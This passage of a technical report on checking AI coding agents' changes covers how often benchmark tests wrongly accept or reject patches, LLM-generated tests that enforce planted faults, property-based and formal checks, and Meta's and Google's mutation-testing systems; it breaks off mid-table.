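| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the stricter tests | Share of passing patches that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
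|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

Every model had the same tasks and original tests, yet those tests passed 3% of the weakest model's wrong attempts and 39% of the strongest model's. A likely reason is that weak models usually fail in obvious ways, such as leaving the problem untouched, while strong ones get the main case right but miss a rarer one.

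This changes how the formula should be used. In the worked example, the worth of a pass fell from 88% to 54% because fewer of the changes were correct while *f* stayed at 20%. In the table, *f* falls along with the share of correct changes, so the two effects largely cancel out. For example, only about 17% of GPT-4o's attempts were correct, but a pass was worth 72%. If the tests had passed 39% of its wrong attempts, as they did for Claude 4.5 Opus, a pass would have been worth only 34%.

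A team therefore cannot assume that a false acceptance rate measured with one agent will hold for the next. A better agent writes fewer wrong changes, but each of them is more likely to pass. Having people examine a random sample of the new agent's passing changes is more reliable, because it directly measures how often a passing change is correct.

The false acceptance rates in the table are rough. They are too low if some of the failed attempts were correct, because they were then calculated from too many wrong attempts, but too high if the stricter tests rejected some correct patches.

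### Correct changes that fail

OpenAI has twice examined how often SWE-bench's tests are unfair to the agent. In 2024, it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 original tasks, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

According to the technology blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the tasks, the tests relied on specific names the description never gave, so an agent that wrote a working function under another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked features the description had not asked for.

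These figures don't give a false rejection rate for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so unfair tasks are probably overrepresented among them. Even if none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed. The audit also counted tasks, whereas a false rejection rate is a share of correct changes. Calculating that rate would require a collection of changes that people had judged correct without looking at the test results.

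OpenAI recommended that others switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

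Three of the four flaws OpenAI describes can make a correct change fail: tests that require one particular implementation, descriptions that leave out something the tests check, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth is tests that check too little, which lets incomplete changes pass. The investigating agents gave this fourth label to 4.1% of all the tasks, and it was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of them.

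SWE-ABS suggests that weak tests are much more common than this. In a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, its stricter tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 97 (65%). However, SWE-ABS counted a task if even one patch was rejected, while OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the task as a whole was broken. OpenAI's filter also drew on records of failed attempts, which make it easier to spot a test that is too strict than one that is too lenient, so its audit is better evidence about false rejection than about false acceptance.

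Models can pass some broken tasks. They had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time of the audit, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses would explain others. A model may also have seen the published fix during training, so it could supply a name that the task description leaves out. Whale Alert reports that models from three companies reproduced exact fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

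OpenAI attributes the strict tests to how software projects work. Developers write a test for a specific change, often after a long discussion that isn't recorded in the issue. The test only has to accept that change, so nobody has a reason to check whether it would also accept a different solution. A company's own tests are written the same way, so an agent can rewrite a function correctly and still fail a test that checks how the old version worked.

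### Why stricter tests can copy the reference patch

Adding tests to catch more wrong changes can make this problem worse. A new test needs an expected result, and the easiest way to get one is to see what the reference patch does. The patch's behaviour includes both what the issue required and choices the developer happened to make, and the two look the same in the output.

Yu and colleagues describe a bug in pytest, a program for running tests, that made it crash when displaying a certain kind of data. The reference patch converts the data to readable text and cuts it off at 42 characters. The number 42 doesn't appear in the issue, and the conversion function normally allows 240 characters. GPT-5 still wrote a test limiting the text to 42 characters. A change that fixed the crash but kept the normal limit would fail that test.

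The researchers had expected this and had the model loosen tests that were too specific. For example, it replaced a check for the exact wording of an error message with a check for its important words. When the researchers read the resulting tests for all 500 tasks, they found that 53 tasks still had tests that required details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether would have reduced the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

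They describe 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. One overly specific test might reject every correct patch for its task or none of them. The hand classification of 100 rejected patches doesn't show how many correct patches were rejected either, because it had no category for correct patches. Wang and colleagues could not reach a verdict on two thirds of the patches they inspected, so some of the 2,184 are probably defensible, and 20% may overstate how many passing patches were wrong.

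The number of patches that a new test rejects is a poor measure of its quality. Wu and colleagues note that running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number accepted or leave it unchanged, so even a badly designed test will appear to find something. They recommend checking whether stricter tests still accept valid alternatives as well as whether they catch more faults. A team rarely has a second correct version of a change to try, but someone can read a random sample of the changes that only the new tests reject.

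## Writing new tests aimed at the change

A team usually needs new tests to check what a change adds or alters, and language models can write them with little effort. Determining the right outcome for each input, which researchers call the oracle problem, is harder than finding inputs that run the new lines.

A model that writes tests for a change often has little information beyond the changed code. If it works out the expected result from that code and the code is wrong, the test treats the fault as correct behaviour. The test then passes, and fails only once somebody repairs the fault.

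### Tests that enforce faults

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged changes from three public Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in the changed functions. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect when given both the correct and the faulty code.

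Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each final test on the faulty version and on the correct one:

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault (passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
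| Reveals the fault (fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests enforced the fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed it. In practice the result would be worse, because most test generators keep only tests that pass on the code they are given, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Of the remaining tests, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) enforced the fault, and the rest could not detect it.

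One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected that error. A programmer would probably have noticed that a function should not fail on its own defaults. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error, so a reviewer with little time could start with those.

The researchers also replayed each project's later history with the faults and tests still in place. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault, mostly because developers seldom rewrote the affected lines and nobody in the study was trying to fix the faults. The projects' own tests did little to expose the faults, with at least one failing on the fault at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

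These rates apply to changes that contain a fault the existing tests miss, so they don't mean that 8% to 17% of all generated tests are harmful. The faults were also small and artificial. A stronger model might do better, but Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that a model that follows instructions more closely could do worse. They tested neither possibility.

### Comparing with the version before the change

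A tester can instead run the same input on the old and new versions and look for differences, using the old version's output as the expected result. The tester doesn't need to understand what the code is for. This works well for changes that should not alter behaviour, such as reorganising code or removing unused parts, because any difference is then suspicious.

Most changes are meant to alter behaviour. Comparing the old and new versions shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change was intended. The comparison also misses faults that both versions share, and it gives no expected result for a feature that the old version lacked.

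### Working from the stated intent

Programmers usually explain the purpose of a change in a title, a summary or an issue description. A model can use these explanations to work out how the changed code should behave, even for a new feature. But they often leave out unusual cases, which is why Wang and colleagues could not tell whether many of the patches they inspected were correct. The model may also misread the explanation.

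A misreading is particularly hard to detect when the same agent writes the code and the test. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix and test the function only for non-empty lists, so the patch passes but the original bug remains. Asking the agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the same case again.

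ExecCritic has one agent write the test and another repair the code. The testing agent sees the issue and the old code but never the repair, and the repairing agent cannot edit the test. This stops an agent from adjusting the test to suit its own code. Both agents could still misread the issue in the same way, especially since ExecCritic's trained agents start from the same model.

### Properties that must hold for every input

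Some statements about a program should be true for every input. For example, sorting a list must not lose any items, and decoding an encoded message must return the original. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs, often at random, and checks such a statement on each one, so nobody has to work out the correct outputs.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, describe a bug in a SymPy function that should produce the derangements of a list, which are the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The faulty version compared each reordering with the sorted list instead of the original, so the fault had no effect if the original was already sorted. The project's tests missed the bug. A property-based test would probably find it within a few tries, because random lists are rarely sorted.

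Random inputs are much less effective against rare conditions. If a share *ε* of inputs triggers a fault, the probability that *k* independent random inputs all miss it is:

```
P(all k inputs miss)  =  (1 − ε)^k
```

If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000. A tester who suspects a particular condition, such as a lost reply, can find the fault with far fewer inputs by generating that condition on purpose.

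A property may also be too weak. For example, a payment function that never charges anyone satisfies the rule that no customer may pay twice. The shop would need a second property to rule that function out, such as requiring every receipt to correspond to a charge.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification states a property in mathematical language. A proof checker such as Lean can then check a proof that the code satisfies the property on every input. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six old bugs in SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. The corrected code satisfies each specification, and a counterexample shows that the faulty code does not. For the derangement bug, the counterexample is the list [1, 0], which the faulty code accepts as a derangement of itself.

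These were favourable cases. The authors knew each bug before they wrote the specification, and they chose the six from about twenty attempts. They also modelled the relevant code in Lean, so their proofs apply to the real Python program only if the model matches it. Each specification covers a single property, and the one for derangements would accept a function that rejected every reordering. The authors describe code that spans several files, stores state or runs several tasks at once as an open problem.

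Models also have trouble writing the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that passed the tests on 142 of 189 small Lean tasks, but it could prove only 29 of those programs correct. It found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the other 113, but the authors think most of them are probably correct, so a missing proof is weak evidence of a fault.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. If a specification for the invented shop assumed that a timeout means no charge went through, the checker could accept a proof that the agent's retry is safe.

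### A test that exposes the double charge

Unlike the stand-in in the agent's own tests, this one takes the money before it times out, and it keeps a record of every charge:

```python
class PaymentStandIn:
    def __init__(self):
        self.charges = []               # one entry per charge that took effect
        self.calls = 0

    def charge(self, card, total, key=None):
        self.calls += 1
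        if key is None or key not in self.charges:
            self.charges.append(key)    # take the money
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise Timeout               # lose the first reply
        return "receipt"

def test_lost_reply_charges_once():
    shop.payments = PaymentStandIn()
    try:
        shop.charge_order(order)
    except Timeout:
        pass
    assert len(shop.payments.charges) == 1
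```

Suppose the old version called the payment service once and passed the timeout error to its caller. It leaves one charge on the record, so the test passes. The agent's version retries after the timeout and leaves two charges, so the test fails. A repaired version passes if it sends the same idempotency key with both attempts, because only one charge is recorded. If it generates a new key for each attempt, the test still fails because there are two charges.

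The expected result comes from the general property that a customer pays once per order, not from the agent's code. The test cannot show whether the real payment service honours the key, because the stand-in is written to honour it.

### How Meta generates catching tests

The hard part of that test was thinking of the lost reply. Meta has a system that asks a language model to think of such risks. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it produces catching tests, which pass on the version before a change and fail on the version after it. The system runs overnight on spare computing capacity. It examines the previous day's changes that a model similar to Meta's risk score has flagged as high-risk, and works as follows:

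1. A language model infers the intent of the change from its code, title and summary.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to carry out that intent could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it plants a matching fault in the old version. The result is a mutant, a copy of the program with one small planted fault.
4. It writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test on the real change. If the test fails, Becker and colleagues call it a weak catch, because the behaviour has changed but may have been meant to.
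6. Fixed rules and language models score the weak catches. Engineers review the promising ones and ask the author of the change whether the new behaviour is intended.

In the shop example, the model might infer that the change should keep a dropped connection from failing an order, and list a double charge as a risk. Whether the resulting test catches the double charge would then depend on the fault the model plants. Suppose it made the old version charge twice every time. A test with a stand-in whose replies always arrive would detect that mutant but pass on the agent's change, which charges twice only after a lost reply. To catch the change, the test would also have to simulate a lost reply.

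Becker and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that skips the intent and treats the change itself as the planted fault. They also tried several methods that ignore the change:

| Method | Tests generated | Weak catches | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-products of other test generation | 13,001 | 29 | Not given |
| Tests of the old version | 4,499 | 89 | 3.6% |
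| Tests of the old version that must run untested lines | 1,440 | 14 | Not given |
| Tests of the old version aimed at planted faults | 754 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Tests aimed at the change, without its intent | 1,621 | 41 | 4.0% |
| Tests aimed at the change, with its intent and risks | 811 | 52 | 7.9% |

Only 2,432 of the 22,126 tests came from the two methods that look at the change. Using the change's intent roughly doubled the share of changes with a weak catch, from 4.0% to 7.9%, with half as many tests. Looking at the change without its intent did little better than plain tests of the old version, although the plain method used more tests per change. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the intent and the list of risks.

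### What Meta's alarms were worth

The engineers manually reviewed 600 weak catches to learn which to ignore. Many came from broken mocks, failures of the test machinery or tests that checked irrelevant details, such as the order of stored items. More promising signs of a real bug were a value that flipped from true to false although nobody had edited the expression behind it, and any new behaviour in a change meant only to reorganise the code.

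The engineers used the language models' scores to discard the least promising alarms, which cut their review work by about 70%. More than 98% of the alarms scored as false were false, but Becker and colleagues point out that almost all the alarms were false, so a filter that rejected everything would also have done well on this measure. They believe they discarded no real faults, but they report no measurement of this.

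One of the fixed rules marks a test as a probable false alarm if the test requires a function to be called a certain number of times. This is sensible, because such a test would also fail a correct retry, but the rule could hide a double charge if the test detected the second payment by counting calls. A test that checked the record of charges would be less likely to be marked as a false alarm.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about alarms. Eight of the alarms were real faults, and the team concluded that four of these would have caused serious failures. Two of the other four led to defensive fixes, and engineers abandoned the changes that had triggered the last two.

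The true-alarm rate was therefore 8 out of 41, or 19.5%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%. Whether one in five is good enough depends on how much work a false alarm causes. Meta limited this work by describing the difference in behaviour and asking engineers whether it was expected, which took them at most a few minutes to answer. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total, which is little time for stopping four serious failures. This leaves out the time the team spent choosing which alarms to report.

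The 19.5% rate covers only alarms that people had already selected, so the rate for unfiltered alarms must be much lower. In a set of 845 changes with known review outcomes, the intent-based tests failed on 17% of the changes that reviewers had accepted and on about 11% of those rejected, reverted or abandoned. A weak catch by itself is therefore poor evidence that a change is bad.

The rate also depends on who answers. An author who has misunderstood the requirement may confirm that faulty behaviour is intended, and someone who submitted an agent's change without reading it closely may not know whether the behaviour is intended.

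Becker and colleagues do not report how many faults the system missed. The intent-based tests raised no alarm for 92% of changes, and some of those changes may have been faulty. The results show that the method can find serious faults at low cost, but they give no reason to trust a change just because the tests raised no alarm. Meta could estimate the misses, at least those that caused severe outages, by counting the severe outages it later traced to changes the system had examined.

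### How well models' tests separate right patches from wrong ones

A catching test can show that a change broke something that used to work, but a fail-to-pass test is needed to show that a change fixes an issue. Tao and colleagues measured how often models write a fail-to-pass test for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, using the reference patch as the correct version. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, succeeded on 22.2% of the issues before the researchers trained it for the task and 62.2% afterward. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 87.8%.

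They then tested whether these tests help an agent repair code. The untrained Qwen model wrote a patch, ExecCritic ran a fixed test on it, and the model could revise the patch up to five times if the test failed. Only the source of the test varied:

| Source of the test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% |
| Untrained Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Trained Qwen model | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
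| SWE-bench's own fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained model gave worse results than no test, probably because they rejected correct patches. ExecCritic submitted a patch as soon as it passed, so a correct first patch could be lost only if the test failed it and the agent then rewrote it incorrectly. A test that wrongly passed a bad first patch didn't make the result worse, because the agent would have submitted that patch without a test.

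Even good tests helped much less on the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate there rose from 61.6% to only 62.3% with tests it wrote itself, but to 73.4% with the benchmark's own tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test of one behaviour may not cover enough, since a typical Pro issue has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for a typical Verified issue.

A test that accepts the reference patch may still misjudge other patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, checked for false acceptance and false rejection with 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks. Each task has on average 45 patches that passed the official tests and 89 that failed them. The researchers had models write tests for each task and ran those tests on all of its patches:

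| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a very strict measure because a single wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches disqualifies a task, and the tests must also fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch. The top three models' scores in this column are too close to rank them.

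The first two columns are more useful to a team that wants to judge one change. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed about half of the correct patches and at most 11.4% of the wrong ones. By the formula in the previous section, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by at least 4.4. If half of the submitted patches are correct, at least 81% of those that pass are correct. But so are about 36% of those that don't pass, and a team that discarded them all would lose about half of its correct patches.

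These figures probably make the models look worse than they would on ordinary work. Lu and colleagues removed the issues that a panel of models could reliably reproduce, and labelled patches as right or wrong according to the official tests. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's test disagreed with the official tests about patches for Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when a global setting listed several network addresses. The model's test did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that fails the official tests. It also required an error when the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue does not mention the order or the empty setting.

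## Planting faults in the code to measure the tests

A team that has run its existing tests and generated new ones still needs to know whether those tests would fail if the code were wrong. Mutation testing checks this with a tool that plants one small fault in the code at a time and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, the fault may have exposed behaviour that the tests don't check. The results help the team decide how much to trust a pass, but they don't show whether the change itself is correct.

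### The procedure

For a change under review, mutation testing works as follows:

1. The tool selects the lines that the change adds or alters. It can skip lines that no test runs, because no test could notice a fault there.
2. It makes mutants, each with one small fault in one of those lines.
3. It discards mutants that do not compile, meaning that the computer cannot turn them into a working program. Every test fails on a broken program, so these failures reveal nothing about the tests.
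4. It runs the tests on each remaining mutant. A test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant kills it.
5. A person or a model inspects the survivors. Some behave exactly like the original, and some differ in ways that do not matter.
6. For the rest, someone adds tests that kill them.

Traditional tools make mutants by applying fixed rules to the code. Google's system uses five rules, and Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, report how 16.9 million of its mutants fared against the tests that already existed:

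| Rule | Example | Share of all mutants | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a statement or block | Remove the line that saves a record | 68.0% | 12.7% |
| Insert an operator before or after a value | `ready` becomes `not ready` | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| Replace a logical connector | `a and b` becomes `a or b` | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| Replace a comparison | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 4.0% | 14.7% |
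| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 1.8% | 13.5% |

### The mutation score

An equivalent mutant is one that behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. The mutation score leaves these out:

```
                             killed mutants
mutation score  =  ──────────────────────────────────
                   all mutants  −  equivalent mutants
```

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants that compile, 10 of them are equivalent, and the tests kill 72. The score is 72 out of 90, or 80%, and better tests could kill the other 18. If nobody identified the equivalent mutants, the score would appear to be 72%, and the team would have to investigate 28 survivors, including 10 that no test can kill.

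Tests that catch 80% of the mutants may catch a different share of real faults, depending on how closely the mutants resemble real faults. A later section examines this resemblance.

### A retry limit that no test checks

In the invented shop example, the agent's function tries to charge a card up to three times. A mutant could change the limit to two:

```python
for attempt in range(2):    # the original has range(3)
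```

Both of the agent's tests run this line, but neither needs a third attempt, so the mutant survives.

A coverage report would show that the two tests miss only the function's last line, which reports a failed payment. Suppose the agent adds a test in which every attempt times out and the function must report a failure. The tests now run every line, but the mutant survives because it also reports a failure, after two attempts instead of three. A mutant with a limit of 300 would survive too, although customers might have to wait through 300 timeouts. To kill both mutants, a test has to count the attempts and require exactly three.

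Killing every mutant of this function would not reveal the double charge, because mutation testing treats the current code as correct and the agent's code has no idempotency key for a mutant to remove. A test written to kill a mutant can even enforce an existing fault, as many of the generated tests in the previous section did.

The method becomes more useful after the agent repairs its function by sending one key per order. A mutant that drops the key passes both of the agent's original tests, because their stand-in never charges the customer before it times out. The team learns from this that neither test protects the repair. The lost-reply test from the previous section kills the mutant, because its stand-in records two charges.

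### Run time, equivalent mutants and pointless survivors

Running the tests again for each mutant takes time. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, on 164 short programming exercises. Making and testing 2,841 mutants took almost two hours. A tool can save time by running only the tests that reach the mutated line, but large programs still produce far too many mutants to test them all.

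Equivalent mutants, which produce the same results as the original code, waste computing time and people's time. For example, replacing `size == 0` with `size <= 0` changes nothing, because a list cannot have a negative length. Removing a cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, slows a program but doesn't change its answers. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. No procedure can identify them all, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike.

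A language model can recognise some equivalent mutants, but its failure to kill a mutant is weak evidence of equivalence. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini experiment with mutants from ten Python projects and write tests to kill them. The model could also declare a mutant equivalent, but when it did so without finding a test that killed the mutant, it was usually wrong.

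Other mutants can be killed but are not worth a test. For example, a mutant may reserve space for 16 items instead of 64 in a list that can grow when needed. A test could check the reserved space, but it would fail whenever a programmer adjusted this harmless detail. When Google began showing mutants to its developers, they classified 85% of the mutants as not worth acting on.

### How Google shows developers only a few mutants

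Google has about two billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so it does not calculate a mutation score. Petrović and colleagues also found that a score gave developers nothing specific to do. Google's system instead shows developers individual planted faults that the tests missed, during code review.

The system considers only lines that the change affects and that at least one test runs. It makes at most one mutant per line and skips lines where mutants rarely lead to useful tests. It then runs the tests and randomly picks from the mutants they fail to catch, up to an average of seven per file. The author and reviewers see each selected mutant as a comment beside the code. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and anyone involved can click "Not useful".

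In a sample of 5,000 changes, making every possible mutant produced a median of 820 per change. Allowing only one mutant per line cut the median to 77, and also skipping unpromising lines cut it to 7. Extra mutants on the same line usually add little information, because the tests usually catch all of them or none.

More than a hundred rules determine which code to skip. The three that helped most cover logging, time settings (such as deadlines and the waits between retries) and configuration flags. Google estimates that they raised the share of useful mutants from about 15% to 80%, and later rules raised it to 89%. But the rules can hide a mutant that matters. If the shop kept its retry limit in a configuration flag, Google's system might never show the mutant that changes it.

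The 89% figure comes from developers' clicks, but they clicked on only 66,798 of the 2.1 million mutants that Google showed them, or about 3%. Developers may be more likely to click on mutants that are clearly useful or clearly annoying, so the share of useful ones among the rest could be quite different.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) compared files from projects that used mutation testing with files from projects that received only coverage reports. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they edited its tests when they next changed it. Coverage reports had no such effect. In files where developers had seen many mutants, fewer mutants survived in later changes, which suggests that the developers had learned to write more thorough tests rather than only killing the mutants they were shown.

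Projects chose whether to use mutation testing rather than being assigned at random, so teams that chose it may have cared more about testing to begin with. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in the size of changes, but could not completely rule out this one.

### How Meta generates mutants for a stated concern

Meta's system ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) starts from a specific worry instead of a set of general rules. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used it to look for gaps in tests that should protect users' privacy. It works as follows:

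1. Engineers supply a description of the concern and an example, such as a past change that involved a privacy bug.
2. A language model rewrites a piece of the program so that it contains a similar bug.
3. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and all the existing tests still pass.
4. A model discards mutants that it considers equivalent to the original.
5. A model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH checks that it does, and that it passes on the original every time.

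Engineers see only the finished tests. An equivalent mutant therefore uses some of Meta's computing time but does not waste engineers' time, since no test can pass on the original code and fail on a copy that behaves identically.

ACH examined 10,795 classes (units of program code) from Meta's Android apps and devices. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, and judged 4,660 of them to be different from the original. From these it generated only 571 tests, but each catches a planted fault that every earlier test had missed. Almost half of them, 277, ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a team that judged tests by coverage alone would have discarded them.

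In December 2024, engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). Messenger's engineers accepted 90 out of 100, while WhatsApp's accepted 50 out of 91. Foster and colleagues suggest the teams may have different standards for which tests to add.

Engineers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy. They accepted many of the others because those tests covered an awkward special case or ran new code. The acceptance rate therefore shows that engineers found the tests useful, but not that the tests protect privacy or will catch real faults. Every ACH test passes on the current code, so it can catch future mistakes but not a bug that is already there. Meta's catching tests, described in the previous section, are meant to find faults in the change itself.

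The model that checked for equivalence did surprisingly well on a sample of 381 mutants that people had classified by hand. Of the mutants it marked as equivalent, 95% were, and it found 96% of all the equivalent ones. These figures depend on a simple preprocessing step that removes added comments. In most of the equivalent mutants, the first model had added a comment about a bug without changing the code. Foster and colleagues attribute the results to how easy such cases are, rather than to the model being especially good at comparing programs.

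### Mutants made by rules and mutants written by models

Fixed rules make mechanical edits, such as flipping a comparison, regardless of what the program is for. A language model can write mutants that resemble a programmer's mistakes, such as misreading the requirement or forgetting an unusual case. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, 2024) compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs and found that the models' mutants were 1.75 times as good at detecting the bugs. However, the share of mutants that failed to compile was about 33 percentage points higher for the models, and the shares of duplicate and equivalent mutants were higher by about 9 and 4 points.

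Model-written mutants also get past existing tests much more often than rule-based ones. *SWE-ABS*, described earlier, used model-written mutants to find weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, and *Probe to Generate* (2026) applied both kinds to the same 500 tasks. Rule-based mutants survived in 50 tasks and model-written ones in 380. A surviving mutant may be equivalent to the original code or a reasonable alternative to it, so some of those 380 tasks may have adequate tests.

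The more useful kind of mutant may depend on how many tests a team is willing to write. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini describe a function in words and then write the function again from that description. Mistakes in this process produced the mutants. The researchers then simulated a developer who adds tests one at a time, each chosen to kill a surviving mutant, and checked whether the tests also exposed a real bug.

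Across 40 real Python bugs, four tests chosen with the model's mutants exposed about 4.3 times as many bugs as four chosen with rule-based mutants. With 30 tests, the ratio fell to 1.7. Beyond about 40 tests, those chosen with rule-based mutants exposed more bugs, eventually reaching 74.5% compared with 44.6% for those chosen with the model's mutants. The model's mutants stopped helping sooner because the tests had already killed all the ones they could. A team with time for only a few tests might therefore start with a model's mutants and use rule-based ones for any later tests, although 40 bugs and one small model are limited evidence for a general rule.

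### Showing the model the tests it has to get past

Most systems that use a language model to write mutants do not show it the existing tests. Kiele and colleagues examined what happens when the model can see them. They used 542 short Python exercises from the HumanEval and MBPP collections, each with a few basic tests and a much larger set of additional ones. The model received the exercise, a correct solution and the basic tests, and had one attempt to write a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests and failed at least one additional test.

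| Method | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the basic tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut (fixed rules) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

When Gemini couldn't see the tests, it mostly wrote bugs that the basic tests already caught. All five models did better with the tests visible, and Gemini did best. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, produced verified faults for only 31.7% of the HumanEval exercises.

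One of the researchers read the 65 Gemini mutants that passed even the additional tests. Nine were equivalent to the original, and seven depended on something the exercise left unclear. The other 49 were real bugs, so Gemini found gaps more often than the table shows.

Running the tests can partly replace showing them to the model. In another experiment, the model got up to two more attempts, each with feedback on why the previous one had failed. Gemini's success rate on HumanEval rose to 98.2% when it was shown the tests and to 83.5% when it wasn't. The model also needed about half as many attempts when it saw the tests.

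The model was searching for gaps in the tests, and it could find one in nearly every small set. The 87.8% therefore does not measure how often the basic tests would miss an ordinary mistake by a programmer or an agent. The exercises are also single functions with an average of three to eight basic tests. Kiele and colleagues have not tried the method on large programs, where the relevant code and tests may be spread over many files.

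### SWE-Mutation and the difficulty of the mutants

A mutation score depends on both how good the tests are and how hard the mutants are to kill. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, show how much the difficulty of the mutants can matter. They made 2,636 mutants for 800 software issues, comprising all 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 300 in nine other programming languages. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 explored each project and planted faults in the reference patch. The researchers kept a mutant only if it failed at least one of the project's fail-to-pass tests, which showed that a test could catch it.

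Seven models from 2025 then wrote tests for the SWE-bench Verified issues without seeing the mutants. Sun and colleagues compared how many mutants those tests killed with the results for two simpler kinds of mutant:

| Source of the mutants | Average killed, seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
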